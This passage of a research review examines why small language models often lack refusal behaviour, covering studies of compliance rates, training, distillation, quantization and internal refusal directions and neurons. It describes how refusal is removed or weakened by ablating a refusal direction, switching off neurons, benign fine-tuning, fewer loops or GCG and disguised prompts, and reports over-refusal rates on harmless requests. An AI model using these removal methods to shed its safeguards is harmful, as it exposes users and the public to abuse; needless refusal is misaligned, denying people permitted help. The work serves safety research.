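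Knowledge matters as well as writing quality. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how dangerous knowledge grows with model size. The team, from the research organization FAR.AI, tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing their refusal behavior. They used two tests:

- A set of open questions about biological weapons showed how often each model complied.
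- A multiple-choice quiz showed how much it knew. The quiz questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge relevant to such weapons.

The models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the weapons questions when their refusal was intact, although Llama 3.3 70B complied much more often. Removing refusal raised compliance to as much as 95% but hardly changed accuracy on the quiz, which means that safety training had affected how often the models answered without removing their knowledge.

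Quiz accuracy did rise with model size, from about 55% for the 1B model to about 85% for the 405B model. Each question has four options, so guessing alone would give 25%. After a standard correction for guessing, the scores are about 40% and 80%, so the 405B model knew roughly twice as much of the material as the 1B model.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied each model's compliance rate by its accuracy to estimate its "effective dangerous capability". The estimate was below 0.05 for most models with refusal intact. If a model without refusal complied 95% of the time, the estimate would be about 0.52 at 1 billion parameters and 0.81 at 405 billion. Losing refusal would therefore raise the estimate substantially even for a 1B model, though more for a 405B model. The Qwen 2.5 family, tested from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

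This measure probably overstates the danger of the smallest models, because recognizing a correct option is much easier than writing a long set of instructions without a serious mistake. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate will be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless quiz.

Very small models often get ordinary facts wrong, which suggests that their instructions might be unreliable too. One part of *SSP-Bench* (Deniz et al.) tests factual knowledge with short questions based on Wikipedia. When the models attempted an answer, Gemma 3 1B was right 46% of the time, compared with 74% for Gemma 3 4B and 86% for Gemma 3 27B. Someone who relied on the 1B model for a procedure with ten factual steps would almost certainly get several of them wrong.

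However, weak knowledge is only a temporary protection. When Qwen 3.5 4B attempted an answer, it was right 83% of the time, nearly as often as Gemma 3 27B. Google DeepMind reports that Gemma 4 E2B scored 43.4% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 42.4% for Gemma 3 27B. E2B uses the equivalent of 2.3 billion parameters, about a tenth as many, though it was allowed to reason at length before answering. Conclusions that small models were harmless in 2024 may not hold for models of the same size today.

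Many kinds of harm require little expert knowledge. A threatening message, a fake appeal for money or encouragement to someone considering self-harm can do damage just by being fluent. Wang and colleagues found that the harmful answers were fluent and coherent in every family they tested, including the repetitive ones. For this kind of abuse, a compliance rate of 70% is serious even in a model with very little knowledge.

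Poor answers could hurt children who use these models. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) wrote 500 questions that a child aged 7 to 11 might ask and had a judge model score the answers from 1 to 5. When nothing in the question showed that a child was asking, Gemma 3 4B scored lowest of 13 models, at 2.74, and a much larger DeepSeek model scored highest, at only 3.31. Every model scored above 3.8 when told the child's age.

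More refusals would not have solved this problem, because in 84% of answers about self-harm, the 13 models refused without giving the child adequate guidance, such as whom to turn to. A model on a family tablet may need to decline the request and also direct the child to a trusted adult.

A model on someone's own device usually runs without a filter, and Wang and colleagues point out that its misuse is harder to trace than when requests pass through a company's servers. Hugging Face users also download small models more often than large ones, so any gap in small models' refusal training reaches many devices.

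The wide distribution of small models is more concerning for everyday abuse, such as harassment and scams, than for weapons development. A free model that writes fluent text on a cheap laptop is already good enough for harassment and scams. Someone who wants expert help with a weapon has little reason to choose a 1B model, since larger open models contain more knowledge and can also lose their refusal behavior.

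## Whether size or training explains the missing refusals

TinyLlama answers most plainly harmful requests, while other models of the same size or smaller refuse nearly all of them. The two likely causes are limited size, which would require a larger model or an external filter, and missing refusal training, which a developer could add without making the model larger.

### The case for size

A small model has to use one limited set of parameters for grammar, facts, following instructions and telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Yi and colleagues argue that helpfulness usually takes priority when these uses compete. They add that compression may worsen the problem. MobiLlama, for example, reuses some parameters in several layers to save memory, which might leave fewer for safety. They did not test either idea directly.

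Developers may also have a stronger reason to leave safety training out of small models. *Code Red!* (Al-Kaswan, Deatc et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which such training reduced performance on other tasks most severely in smaller models. Size could therefore affect refusal through the developer's decision, even if a small network can learn to refuse.

Average compliance rates seem to support size as the explanation. In Yi and colleagues' direct-request results, the seven models below 2 billion parameters complied with 20.2% of harmful requests on average, and the six models with 2 to 4 billion complied with 5.0%.

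Al-Kaswan and colleagues found a weaker trend with model size. They sent 509 harmful programming requests, on subjects such as malware and software piracy, to 70 models. A classifier sorted the responses into harmful answers, harmful answers with a warning, harmless help and refusals. Among the models whose size is public, larger ones gave fewer harmful answers without a warning (a correlation of −0.27, where −1 is a perfect downward line and 0 is no trend) and refused more often (+0.21). The share of harmless help hardly changed with size (−0.01), although the paper describes larger models as more helpful.

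A correlation of −0.27 means that size accounts for only about 7% of the variation in harmful answers (0.27² ≈ 0.07). All 70 models have at least 3 billion parameters, so the result provides little evidence about smaller models. As an explanation unrelated to capacity, Al-Kaswan and colleagues also suggest that organizations able to train very large models can afford more safety work.

Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has better evidence that size matters, because it compares models from one developer. Meta fine-tuned versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters on different mixtures of safety data and ordinary helpful conversations, then measured how often each version gave an unsafe answer and how often it refused a harmless request. The 8B models needed a larger share of safety data to become about as safe as the 70B models, and they had a worse trade-off between unsafe answers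 and needless refusals. Meta attributes this to the larger models' better ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

In the Llama 3 experiment, the 8-billion-parameter models needed more examples to learn refusal than the 70-billion-parameter models, but they reached comparable safety once they had enough. Both sizes are above the small range, and outsiders cannot repeat Meta's tests because the test sets are internal.

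Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) offers some support for the idea that small models refuse less selectively. On XSTest, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) refused 75.0% of the harmful requests and 23.2% of the harmless ones. Phi-3-medium (14 billion) refused a similar share of the harmful requests (79.0%) but only about half as many of the harmless ones (12.4%). The 7-billion version doesn't fit this pattern, since it refused 96.5% of the harmful requests and 26.4% of the harmless ones.

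*Think Before Refusal* (2025) reports a similar advantage for larger models. Fine-tuning models to reflect on a request's safety before answering reduced unnecessary refusals, and this worked better in the larger versions within the Llama 2 and Gemma 2 families.

However, over-refusal isn't inevitable at 1 billion parameters, as Gemma 3 1B's low rate in SSP-Bench shows.

### Comparing models of the same size

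Models of about the same size differ widely in how often they refuse, which suggests that size is not the main cause. In tests by Yi and colleagues, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, complied with 63.8% of direct requests, compared with 14.5% for MiniCPM 1B and 2.0% for Llama 3.2 1B. The gap between TinyLlama and Llama held across all five test sets, with TinyLlama's rate ranging from 54.1% to 75.4% and Llama's from 1.0% to 5.4%. Yi and colleagues concluded that size was not the primary factor, but later in the paper they cited limited parameters to explain why small models do worse than large ones.

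Nearly all of the apparent size effect comes from three models, TinyLlama, MobileLLaMA and MobiLlama. Without them, the other four models below 2 billion parameters average 6.4%, close to the 5.0% average for the six larger models.

Wang and colleagues found an even wider gap between MobileLLaMA 1.4B, which complied with 77.1% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which complied with 8.6%. Dolly v2 7B complied with 67.1%, although it is 14 times the size of Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which complied with 12.9%.

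Comparisons within model families do not favour the larger models either. Wang and colleagues tested 15 generations of models at more than one size. The largest version complied more often than the smallest in eight of them, less often in six and equally often in one. Many of these differences amount to only a few questions out of 70, so they show no consistent direction. Qwen 1.5 is especially irregular:

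| Qwen 1.5 version | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.4% |
| 1.8B | 52.9% |
| 4B | 11.4% |
| 7B | 18.6% |

The 1.8B version did much worse than a version with less than a third of its parameters. Something other than limited capacity must explain the gap, perhaps a difference in fine-tuning.

Rates can also vary widely among models of the same size. Seven releases of TinyLlama's chat model, all with 1.1 billion parameters, had rates between 47.1% and 72.9%.

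Al-Kaswan and colleagues' results include two Llama 2 models of the same size, both larger than the small models this report covers. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta tuned, had the fifth-lowest share of harmful answers among the 70 models. Nous Hermes Llama 2 13B, which Nous Research tuned, had the second-highest. Nous Research reports training its models to follow instructions without refusing on moral grounds.

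The comparison of TinyLlama with Llama 3.2 shows that a model with about a billion parameters can decline plain harmful requests. It does not prove that TinyLlama complied because it lacked refusal training, since the two models differ in other ways. Meta trained Llama 3.2 on about 9 trillion tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), while TinyLlama's developers used about 3 trillion.

Meta also made Llama 3.2 1B partly by pruning, which means cutting parts out of a larger trained network, and by distillation from larger models. Some of its ability to recognize harm may therefore come from those larger models. A developer who trains a 1B model from scratch might have to work harder to get the same result.

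Yi and colleagues did not measure how many harmless requests Llama 3.2 1B declines, so its 2.0% rate may come with unnecessary refusals. The rate also does not show whether a model with 135 million parameters could do as well.

### What developers disclose about refusal training

If training explains the gap, the developers of the models that refuse well should have trained them to refuse. These developers report that they did, in varying detail. Meta states on its *LLaMA 3.2 1B Instruct* page that it used SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback to align the models with human preferences for "helpfulness and safety". The page does not specify how much of the data consisted of refusals.

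Microsoft gives a much fuller account of Phi-3. It trained the models in what it calls a "break-fix" cycle:

1. Researchers assembled safety data, partly by taking public datasets and having GPT-4 write new responses.
2. They mixed this data with ordinary training data in both the SFT and DPO stages.
3. They ran automatic tests and chose the most promising versions.
4. A separate team tried to make those versions produce harmful content. Some of its prompts asked directly, as a typical user might, and others used codes, known jailbreaks or long conversations.
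5. The researchers identified the remaining weaknesses and created data to address them in the next round.

Microsoft compared the Phi-3 models before and after several rounds of training, using prompts from the team that had attacked them. Harmful content fell by 75% on average. The models stayed the same size, so size cannot explain the drop. But the attackers' findings had guided the training data, so the improvement on unfamiliar prompts may have been smaller.

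The same report compares Phi-3 with models from outside the cycle. On XSTest, Mistral 7B refused 4.0% of harmful requests, while Phi-3-small, also with 7 billion parameters, refused 96.5%. Phi-2 (2.7 billion) refused 1.5%, against 75.0% for Phi-3-mini. The Phi-2 comparison is less fair because Microsoft released Phi-2 as a base model.

Google DeepMind is less specific about how it trained Gemma 4. The company filtered unsafe and toxic outputs from its fine-tuning data and used "train-time mitigations" to bring the models into line with its safety policies. It mentions training on refusals only as a way to reduce invented facts, and a model can learn to say "I don't know who won that match" without learning to decline a request for malware. The Gemma models in the two 2025 comparisons are also from earlier generations, so a report about Gemma 4 cannot establish how Google trained them.

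Little is documented about how the models that comply most often with harmful requests were trained. TinyLlama's developers name their two chat datasets and mention no refusal training. Wang and colleagues list training data and techniques for SmolLM, MobileLLaMA and Dolly, and none of the entries mentions safety.

| Model | What the record shows | Refusal or safety training | Harmful compliance in Wang and colleagues' test |
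|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | Safety data in SFT and DPO, over several rounds | Documented in detail | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SFT and human feedback for helpfulness and safety | Documented briefly | 21.4% |
| Gemma 4 | Filtered data and unspecified mitigations | Documented in general terms | Not tested |
| TinyLlama Chat v1.0 | UltraChat and UltraFeedback | None documented | 71.4% |
| SmolLM 1.7B | The SmolLM text collection | None documented | 71.4% |
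| Dolly v2 3B | The Pile and 15,000 instruction examples | None documented | 75.7% |
| MobileLLaMA 1.4B | The RedPajama text collection | None documented | 77.1% |

The table fits the training explanation, but models marked "none documented" may still have had safety training. Wang and colleagues' list mostly covers pretraining text and technical features of the network. Its entry for Phi-3 also omits safety training, though Microsoft describes a great deal of it.

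Al-Kaswan and colleagues describe two other model families, Dolphin and OpenHermes, whose developers deliberately used training data without refusals or moral commentary. Most of these models gave more harmful answers than the original models they were built from. Dolphin Llama 3 70B was an exception, with the eighth-lowest share of harmful answers, although that ranking excludes harmful answers that came with a warning. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that these models may keep some refusal behavior from the original models, or that the filtering missed some refusals in the training data.

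An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives a further clue about the undocumented models. They added a reminder to be responsible and not to produce harmful content to the models' prompts. Against GCG, an attack that adds odd characters to a request, the reminder substantially lowered harmful compliance in families that already refused well, such as Qwen and Gemma. It did little for SmolLM, StableLM and H2O-Danube, and MobileLLaMA's rate rose slightly. Missing refusal training would produce this pattern, because a reminder can only prompt a model to refuse if the model has learned to do so, but poor instruction-following could also produce it.

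### Why a more capable model can comply more

In the first SmolLM generation, larger models complied more. The version with 135 million parameters gave harmful answers to 48.6% of direct requests, the 360-million version to 68.6% and the 1.7-billion version to 71.4%. The first increase is 14 questions out of 70, which is unlikely to be chance, but the second is only two questions.

This is the opposite of what the case for size predicts, but it makes sense for a model that has not learned to refuse. To give a harmful answer, a model must be able to understand the request and write a relevant reply, and it must not decline. If *a* is the share of requests it is able to answer and *r* is the share of those that it refuses, then

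harmful compliance rate = *a* × (1 − *r*).

If a model never refuses, *r* is zero and its harmful compliance rate equals *a*. If a larger version can answer 70% of requests instead of 50%, its rate rises from 50% to 70%. If both versions refuse 95% of the requests they could answer, the same gain in ability raises the rate only from 2.5% to 3.5%.

Greater ability can therefore make a model without refusal training look much less safe while hardly affecting a well-trained one. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that SmolLM's rates rose because the larger models followed instructions better. The later SmolLM2 models do not repeat the pattern. Their rates at the same three sizes are 47.1%, 52.9% and 44.3%. Differences that small could be chance, or the largest model could have learned to refuse a little more.

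The formula also helps explain how models respond to disguised requests. A good disguise lowers *r*, even in a model with refusal training, so ability matters more. Yi and colleagues tested five kinds of disguise and found that the average rate of harmful answers rose from 34.3% for Qwen 2.5 0.5B to 41.9% for the 1.5B version and 50.4% for the 3B version. For Llama 3.2, it rose from 7.4% at 1B to 23.5% at 3B.

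Yi and colleagues nevertheless state that larger size is more strongly linked to better safety when prompts are disguised. Their table does not support this for small models. The average rate was 29.5% for the seven models below 2 billion parameters and 32.9% for the six with 2 to 4 billion. The three larger models in the study, with 7 or 8 billion, averaged 24.9%.

### How later training can weaken refusal

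A model may comply because its developers never taught it to refuse, or because a later training step weakened what it had learned. Among the models that Wang and colleagues tested, MiniCPM 2B is the best example of the second possibility. After SFT, it gave harmful answers to 13 of 70 direct requests (18.6%). The version that had also gone through DPO had the same number of parameters but gave harmful answers to 32 (45.7%), an increase too large to attribute to chance.

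Wang and colleagues conclude that models after SFT are usually 10–40% more robust than their DPO counterparts. On direct requests, however, the other three pairs they tested show little or no clear difference:

| Model | SFT version | DPO version |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM 2B | 18.6% | 45.7% |
| H2O-Danube2 1.8B | 41.4% | 51.4% |
| OLMo 7B | 32.9% | 32.7% |
| H2O-Danube 1.8B | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The gap for H2O-Danube2 is seven questions, which could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues read the DPO models' responses and found that the models often began by rejecting a harmful request but then complied.

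Whether DPO weakens refusal depends on which answers the training data prefers. Meta included harmful and borderline requests in its DPO data for Llama 3 to reinforce safety, and Microsoft did much the same for Phi-3. General-purpose preference data alone provides no such reinforcement, and the OLMo experiment by Lu and colleagues showed how much refusal can decrease as a result.

The effect of distillation is harder to judge. DeepSeek made a series of small reasoning models by training existing models on text generated by its much larger R1. Its 1.5B model gave harmful answers to 27.1% of direct requests in Wang and colleagues' test, compared with 8.6% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct. At 7 billion parameters, the rates were 51.4% and 25.7%. The distilled models' reasoning usually began by restating the harmful question as a problem to solve, without addressing whether to answer it.

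According to its release notes, DeepSeek built the distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model specialized in mathematics. The distilled model may therefore never have had the refusal training that the instruction-tuned Qwen model received. Wang and colleagues call the instruction-tuned model its "base counterpart" and treat the gap between the two as damage from distillation. Their comparison shows that training on R1's reasoning did not produce a model that refuses as well as Qwen's own assistant, but it cannot show that distillation removed anything.

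Yi and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness. DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B complied with 47.4% of direct requests, against 5.9% for Llama 3 8B. But DeepSeek started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a later release than the Llama 3 8B assistant it was compared with.

Yi and colleagues offer an explanation that works in either case. If the training text contains little about safety, a small model distilled from a larger one can learn its reasoning without learning when to refuse. Meta also used distillation for Llama 3.2 1B, the model with the 2.0% compliance rate, so distillation alone is not the problem. Developers can add examples that teach reasoning models to consider whether they should answer.

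### Compression and faster settings

Most people who run a small model on a phone or laptop use a quantized copy, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 16. Rounding the parameters could weaken refusal. Yi and colleagues tested three quantized versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, two at 4 bits and one at 8, and found no obvious loss of safety. Some versions resisted attacks slightly better than the original.

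The quantized copies of the model were tested only on disguised requests. The original already gave harmful answers to these 41.9% of the time, compared with 1.3% for direct requests, so a test on direct requests would have been more likely to reveal a loss of refusal. With only one model tested, the result is mildly reassuring for users of quantized copies, and it gives no reason to blame quantization for the high rates of harmful answers from models such as TinyLlama.

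Ordinary generation settings also seem to matter little. Al-Kaswan and colleagues adjusted four settings, including the one that controls randomness, in ten models to try to make the answers as harmful as possible, but the share of harmful answers barely changed.

In looped models, a newer kind of small model also called recurrent-depth models, the number of loops matters much more. These models pass their internal state through the same block of parameters several times before producing each piece of text, and running fewer loops makes them faster and cheaper. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) reported in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* that looped models refused less and gave more harmful help when they ran with fewer loops, even at settings where they kept most of their mathematical ability.

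Lowering the number of loops in a looped model changes none of its parameters, so the model can lose refusals without becoming smaller or being trained further. Its published safety score may then be wrong for the faster setting that people use. Azizi and colleagues largely prevented the loss of refusals by varying the number of loops during safety training, so that the model also learned to refuse at faster settings.

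## Whether small models have a refusal mechanism inside them

A refusal rate shows how often a model refuses, but not whether a mechanism inside the network causes the refusals. A model might refuse nine harmful requests in ten by reacting only to a few trigger words, or it might detect that requests are harmful and still refuse none of them. Experiments that change a network's activity have found an internal refusal mechanism in small models that refuse reliably, including at least one with half a billion parameters. There is much less evidence about the models that comply most often.

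### The refusal direction

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, its internal state at a given point in the text is a list of numbers called an activation. In Qwen3 1.7B, the list has 2,048 numbers.

To find a refusal direction, researchers give the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other:

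*r* = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

Suppose a model's activation has only two numbers. Two harmful requests produce (6, 5) and (8, 7), which average (7, 6). Two harmless requests produce (2, 2) and (4, 4), which average (3, 3). The refusal direction is the difference between these averages, (7, 6) − (3, 3) = (4, 3), which has length 5.

An activation's position along this arrow is (4 × the first number + 3 × the second) ÷ 5. The harmful average is at 9.2 and the harmless average at 4.2. A new request with the activation (6, 6) is at 8.4, so by this measure it looks harmful.

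This calculation produces an arrow for any two sets of requests, even if the arrow has nothing to do with refusal. A correlation between the arrow and refusals is therefore weak evidence that the arrow plays a part in refusing, since activations contain a lot of information that doesn't. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, for example, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) could usually tell from a model's activation whether a request was relatively long or short, but nobody thinks that models refuse requests because of their length.

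Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing the activation directly. They can add the arrow to the activation of a harmless request, moving it from (3, 3) to (7, 6). If the model then refuses, the added activity caused the refusal. They can also set the activation's component along the arrow to zero, changing nothing else. If the model then stops refusing harmful requests, it needed that component to refuse.

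*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, introduced this pair of tests for refusal in 2024 and applied them to 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing one direction sharply reduced refusals of 100 harmful instructions and led the models to write harmful answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. This held for the two smallest models, Qwen 1.8B and Gemma 2B, as well as the largest. However, all 13 had been through safety training and refused nearly all harmful requests before the tests, so the study could not show what happens in a model that rarely refuses.

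In a newer audit, *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested seven small instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite 3.1 families, with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. They estimated in advance how many trials each claim would need, then tested the claim on new requests under a rule that limits the chance of a false positive to 5%.

The refusal result covers the five models that refused most, which normally refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests. Removing one direction reduced refusals to at most 1.4% of 572 harmful requests, and adding a direction made the models refuse 94.5% to 99.8% of harmless ones. The model that refused 65% of the time depended on a single direction as heavily as the one that refused 91% of the time.

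He and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if a refusal phrase appeared in its first 12 tokens, or about ten words. Their result therefore shows that one direction controls how these small models begin an answer, but not whether the models went on to give usable harmful help. Arditi and colleagues did check for this, using a guard model.

### One direction or several

One direction can be enough to switch refusals on or off, but studies from 2026 find several directions involved. The word "single" in the 2024 title could therefore be misread to mean that there is only one.

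Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of prompt that a model might decline, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were partly similar but clearly differed.

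Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly changed how it refused, such as by citing a policy or asking for missing details. Removing a direction separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. Without the safety direction, models largely stopped refusing on safety grounds but still declined about 30–50% of the prompts that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. Adding directions is therefore a poor way to find out how many parts a refusal mechanism has.

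*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes a 2025 result by Wollschläger and colleagues in which whole families of directions could each control refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that refusals of harmless requests vary along more dimensions than refusals of harmful ones. If so, adjusting one direction is unlikely to fix over-refusal.

Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a smaller model can also have several refusal directions. Its training method deliberately builds them into a model. In Gemma 2 2B, six directions each reduced compliance with harmless requests to below 80% when researchers added them one at a time, and two of the six reduced it to below 10%. The 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 ended up with only four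 such directions.

### Neurons for the decision and neurons for the wording

A direction is a pattern across the whole activation. Researchers have also looked for individual neurons responsible for refusal. A neuron is a small unit within a layer, and its activity is a single number.

In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of eight Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they identified the 0.1% of neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, then switched those neurons off. They counted refusals by phrase matching. The table gives refusal rates on 100 harmful prompts before and after the neurons were switched off, for the models within or near the small range.

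| Model | Instruction-tuned, main test | Instruction-tuned, second test | Base model, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90% → 34% | 43.4% → 20.2% | 2.0% → 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84% → 47% | 57.6% → 26.3% | 4.0% → 8.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93% → 12% | 97.0% → 26.3% | 5.1% → 3.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 90% → 58% | 92.9% → 34.3% | 14.1% → 11.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87% → 2% | 82.8% → 13.1% | 20.2% → 16.2% |

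Refusals fell in every instruction-tuned model, and the answers remained fluent. The paper's headline claim is a reduction of more than 50% at every size, but in the main test refusals fell by only 44% in the 3B Llama model and 36% in the 3B Qwen model.

A bigger problem is that Llama 3.2 1B refused 90% of the prompts in one test and 43% in the other before anyone had switched off a neuron. Herring and colleagues attribute such gaps to the smaller set of examples used to choose neurons for the second test, but that choice cannot affect a model they had not yet altered. Something else must have differed, perhaps the prompt format or the scoring. The effect has the same direction in both tests, so its direction is more trustworthy than its size.

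Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, found that neurons can strongly affect refusals without affecting whether the model refuses. Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. Liu and colleagues subtracted the average score for openings such as "Sure" from that for openings such as "Sorry", and looked for neurons that widened or narrowed this gap.

In Qwen3 4B, about 50 neurons, or 0.014% of the model's neurons of this type, set the wording of refusals, but the model's decision to refuse doesn't depend on them. Switching them off changed the format of 80% of the answers to 520 harmful prompts, but only three answers complied with the request, and all three carried disclaimers.

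This result casts doubt on any neuron study that relies on phrase matching. Herring and colleagues' own results hint at this problem. When they switched off the neurons, stock refusal phrases became much rarer in both the Qwen and Llama models. But the scores a judge model gave for how fully each answer complied rose by an average of 31% for the Qwen models and only 6% for the Llama models. Some of the altered Llama answers may have been refusals worded differently, or compliant answers too poor to score highly.

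The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Herring and colleagues switched off about seven times the share of neurons and chose them differently, so they may have reached parts of the network that affect the decision to refuse. Their altered Llama 3.2 1B began an actual guide to picking a lock, which it had previously refused to give. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) describes both possibilities in models that read images as well as text. All ten models tested had between 48 and 130 neurons that affected refusal, but in some of them, switching these neurons off mainly removed the standard refusal phrases.

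Model families also differ. Liu and colleagues report that the neurons they targeted accounted for 61% of the gap between "Sorry" and "Sure" in a Qwen model, while switching off the corresponding neurons in Gemma had no effect. A researcher who tested Gemma with only this method could wrongly conclude that the model has no refusal mechanism.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

To refuse selectively, a model must distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and link that distinction to a refusal. A model that makes the distinction but lacks the link will comply as readily as one that cannot tell the requests apart.

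The base models in Herring and colleagues' study seem to lack a link between recognizing harmful prompts and refusing them. Their late layers contained neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts, much like those in the instruction-tuned versions. Changing the activity of these neurons altered what the base models wrote about but did not make them refuse. When asked how to pick a lock, the base version of Llama 3.2 1B repeated the question. With the neurons switched off, it said that lock picking is a skill people can learn, and with their activity doubled, it began to describe picking a padlock. In the instruction-tuned version, doubling the activity of the corresponding neurons made the refusal firmer.

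Herring and colleagues conclude that the base model already distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that fine-tuning connects this distinction to refusal. That is plausible, but their evidence has two gaps. Neurons that respond differently to harmful prompts may be tracking vocabulary or subject matter rather than harm. The base models also rarely refused, so switching neurons off could not reduce refusals by much. The claim therefore depends mostly on the finding that increasing the neurons' activity did not produce refusals, which the paper illustrates with individual answers.

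Cao and colleagues provide much firmer evidence that a model can recognize a harmful request without refusing it. They took eight chat models that were good at refusing harmful requests and fine-tuned them on ordinary, harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

Whether fine-tuning weakened refusal depended heavily on the type of data. In the main set of experiments, training on general instructions and coding tasks weakened it in 54 of 63 fine-tunes. Training on mathematics problems or medical exam questions almost never did, except in the versions of one OLMo model trained on mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, refused to explain how to rob a bank before fine-tuning. It began to list steps after training on 1,600 general instruction examples, but still refused after the same amount of training on mathematics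 problems.

Cao and colleagues then tested whether the weakened models still represented harmful requests differently from harmless ones. Before fine-tuning, they had trained probes on each original model. A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from an activation, in this case whether the request is harmful. They applied these probes, without retraining them, to all the fine-tuned versions at the end of the user's request and at the end of the chat template, just before the answer begins.

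| What the original probe found | Versions that kept refusing | Versions with weakened refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of harmful from harmless at the end of the request, compared with the original model | 101% | 103% |
| The same separation just before the answer | 87% | 38% |

At the end of the request, the probe distinguished harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, harmful requests had drifted towards the harmless side, and they had drifted further in versions whose compliance had risen more. In the weakened versions, a probe using its original cutoff missed a median of 39% of harmful requests just before the answer, but at most 3% at the end of the request.

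The models had therefore kept information about harm but used it less when starting an answer. Any fine-tuning would be expected to cause some loss just before the answer, and a probe for the length of the request also got worse there. But the loss of the harm signal matched the loss of refusal far more closely than the length probe's decline did. *Minionese* describes a compatible finding by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who located separate directions for harmfulness and refusal at these two points and found that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction while leaving the harmfulness direction in place.

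Cao and colleagues point out that a model does not necessarily use a signal that researchers can read inside it. Their models had 8 to 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for a model with 1 billion. If it does, it could explain cases such as MiniCPM 2B, whose harmful compliance more than doubled after DPO. However, Cao and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, not DPO.

Lu and colleagues have indirect evidence from a smaller model. They made six versions of OLMo 2 1B that differed in the last part of their pretraining data. The six refused at nearly the same rate after identical SFT, but at substantially different rates after the same DPO recipe. They measured only behavior, but the versions must have differed internally in some way that their refusal rates after SFT did not show.

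### Base models that already refuse

*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that base models often refuse harmful instructions, which is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning supplies the link between recognizing harm and refusing. The study gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of them, compared with 90% for the chat versions. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless instructions, so the base models were not declining at random.

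Qwen 1.5 0.5B, with only half a billion parameters, has a working internal refusal mechanism before any chat fine-tuning. Adding a refusal direction made the base model refuse more often, even when the direction came from the chat version, and removing the direction almost eliminated its refusals.

This appears to conflict with Herring and colleagues, whose small base models refused between 2% and 14% of harmful prompts and did not refuse more when researchers increased the activity of selected neurons. The two teams used different models, and changing a few neurons differs from adding a direction to the whole activation. Kissane and colleagues also put the requests in a chat format, and warn that small changes to the prompt can greatly alter a base model's refusal rate. The label "assistant" alone may make a refusal a likely continuation of the text.

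Researchers disagree about where such refusals come from. One explanation is that text written by chatbots got into the pretraining data. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 both came out after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when its answers began to spread across the web, and many of their refusals closely resemble a chatbot's.

Kissane and colleagues tested this explanation with LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, so chatbot text cannot be the whole explanation. Its refusals were different, however, and often short and blunt. Adding a direction calculated from the base model tended to produce what the researchers call an "incompetent refusal", in which the model claims that it doesn't understand or can't help. Removing the direction did not stop the base model from refusing, although the same test worked on its chat version. LLaMA 1 may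 refuse by some other mechanism, or it may be too weak to give clear results.

Another explanation is that developers now pretrain models on more than raw web text. After the post appeared, the researcher Lawrence Chan pointed to the filtered and machine-written text in modern pretraining data. Qwen2's developers disclosed that its pretraining data included instruction examples and text written by earlier Qwen models, and Google filtered Gemma 2's data to reduce unsafe content. Qwen 1.5 may have been trained on similar data, but its developers have not said so. If it was, calling Qwen 1.5 a "base model" is misleading, and its refusals may come from something close to deliberate refusal training.

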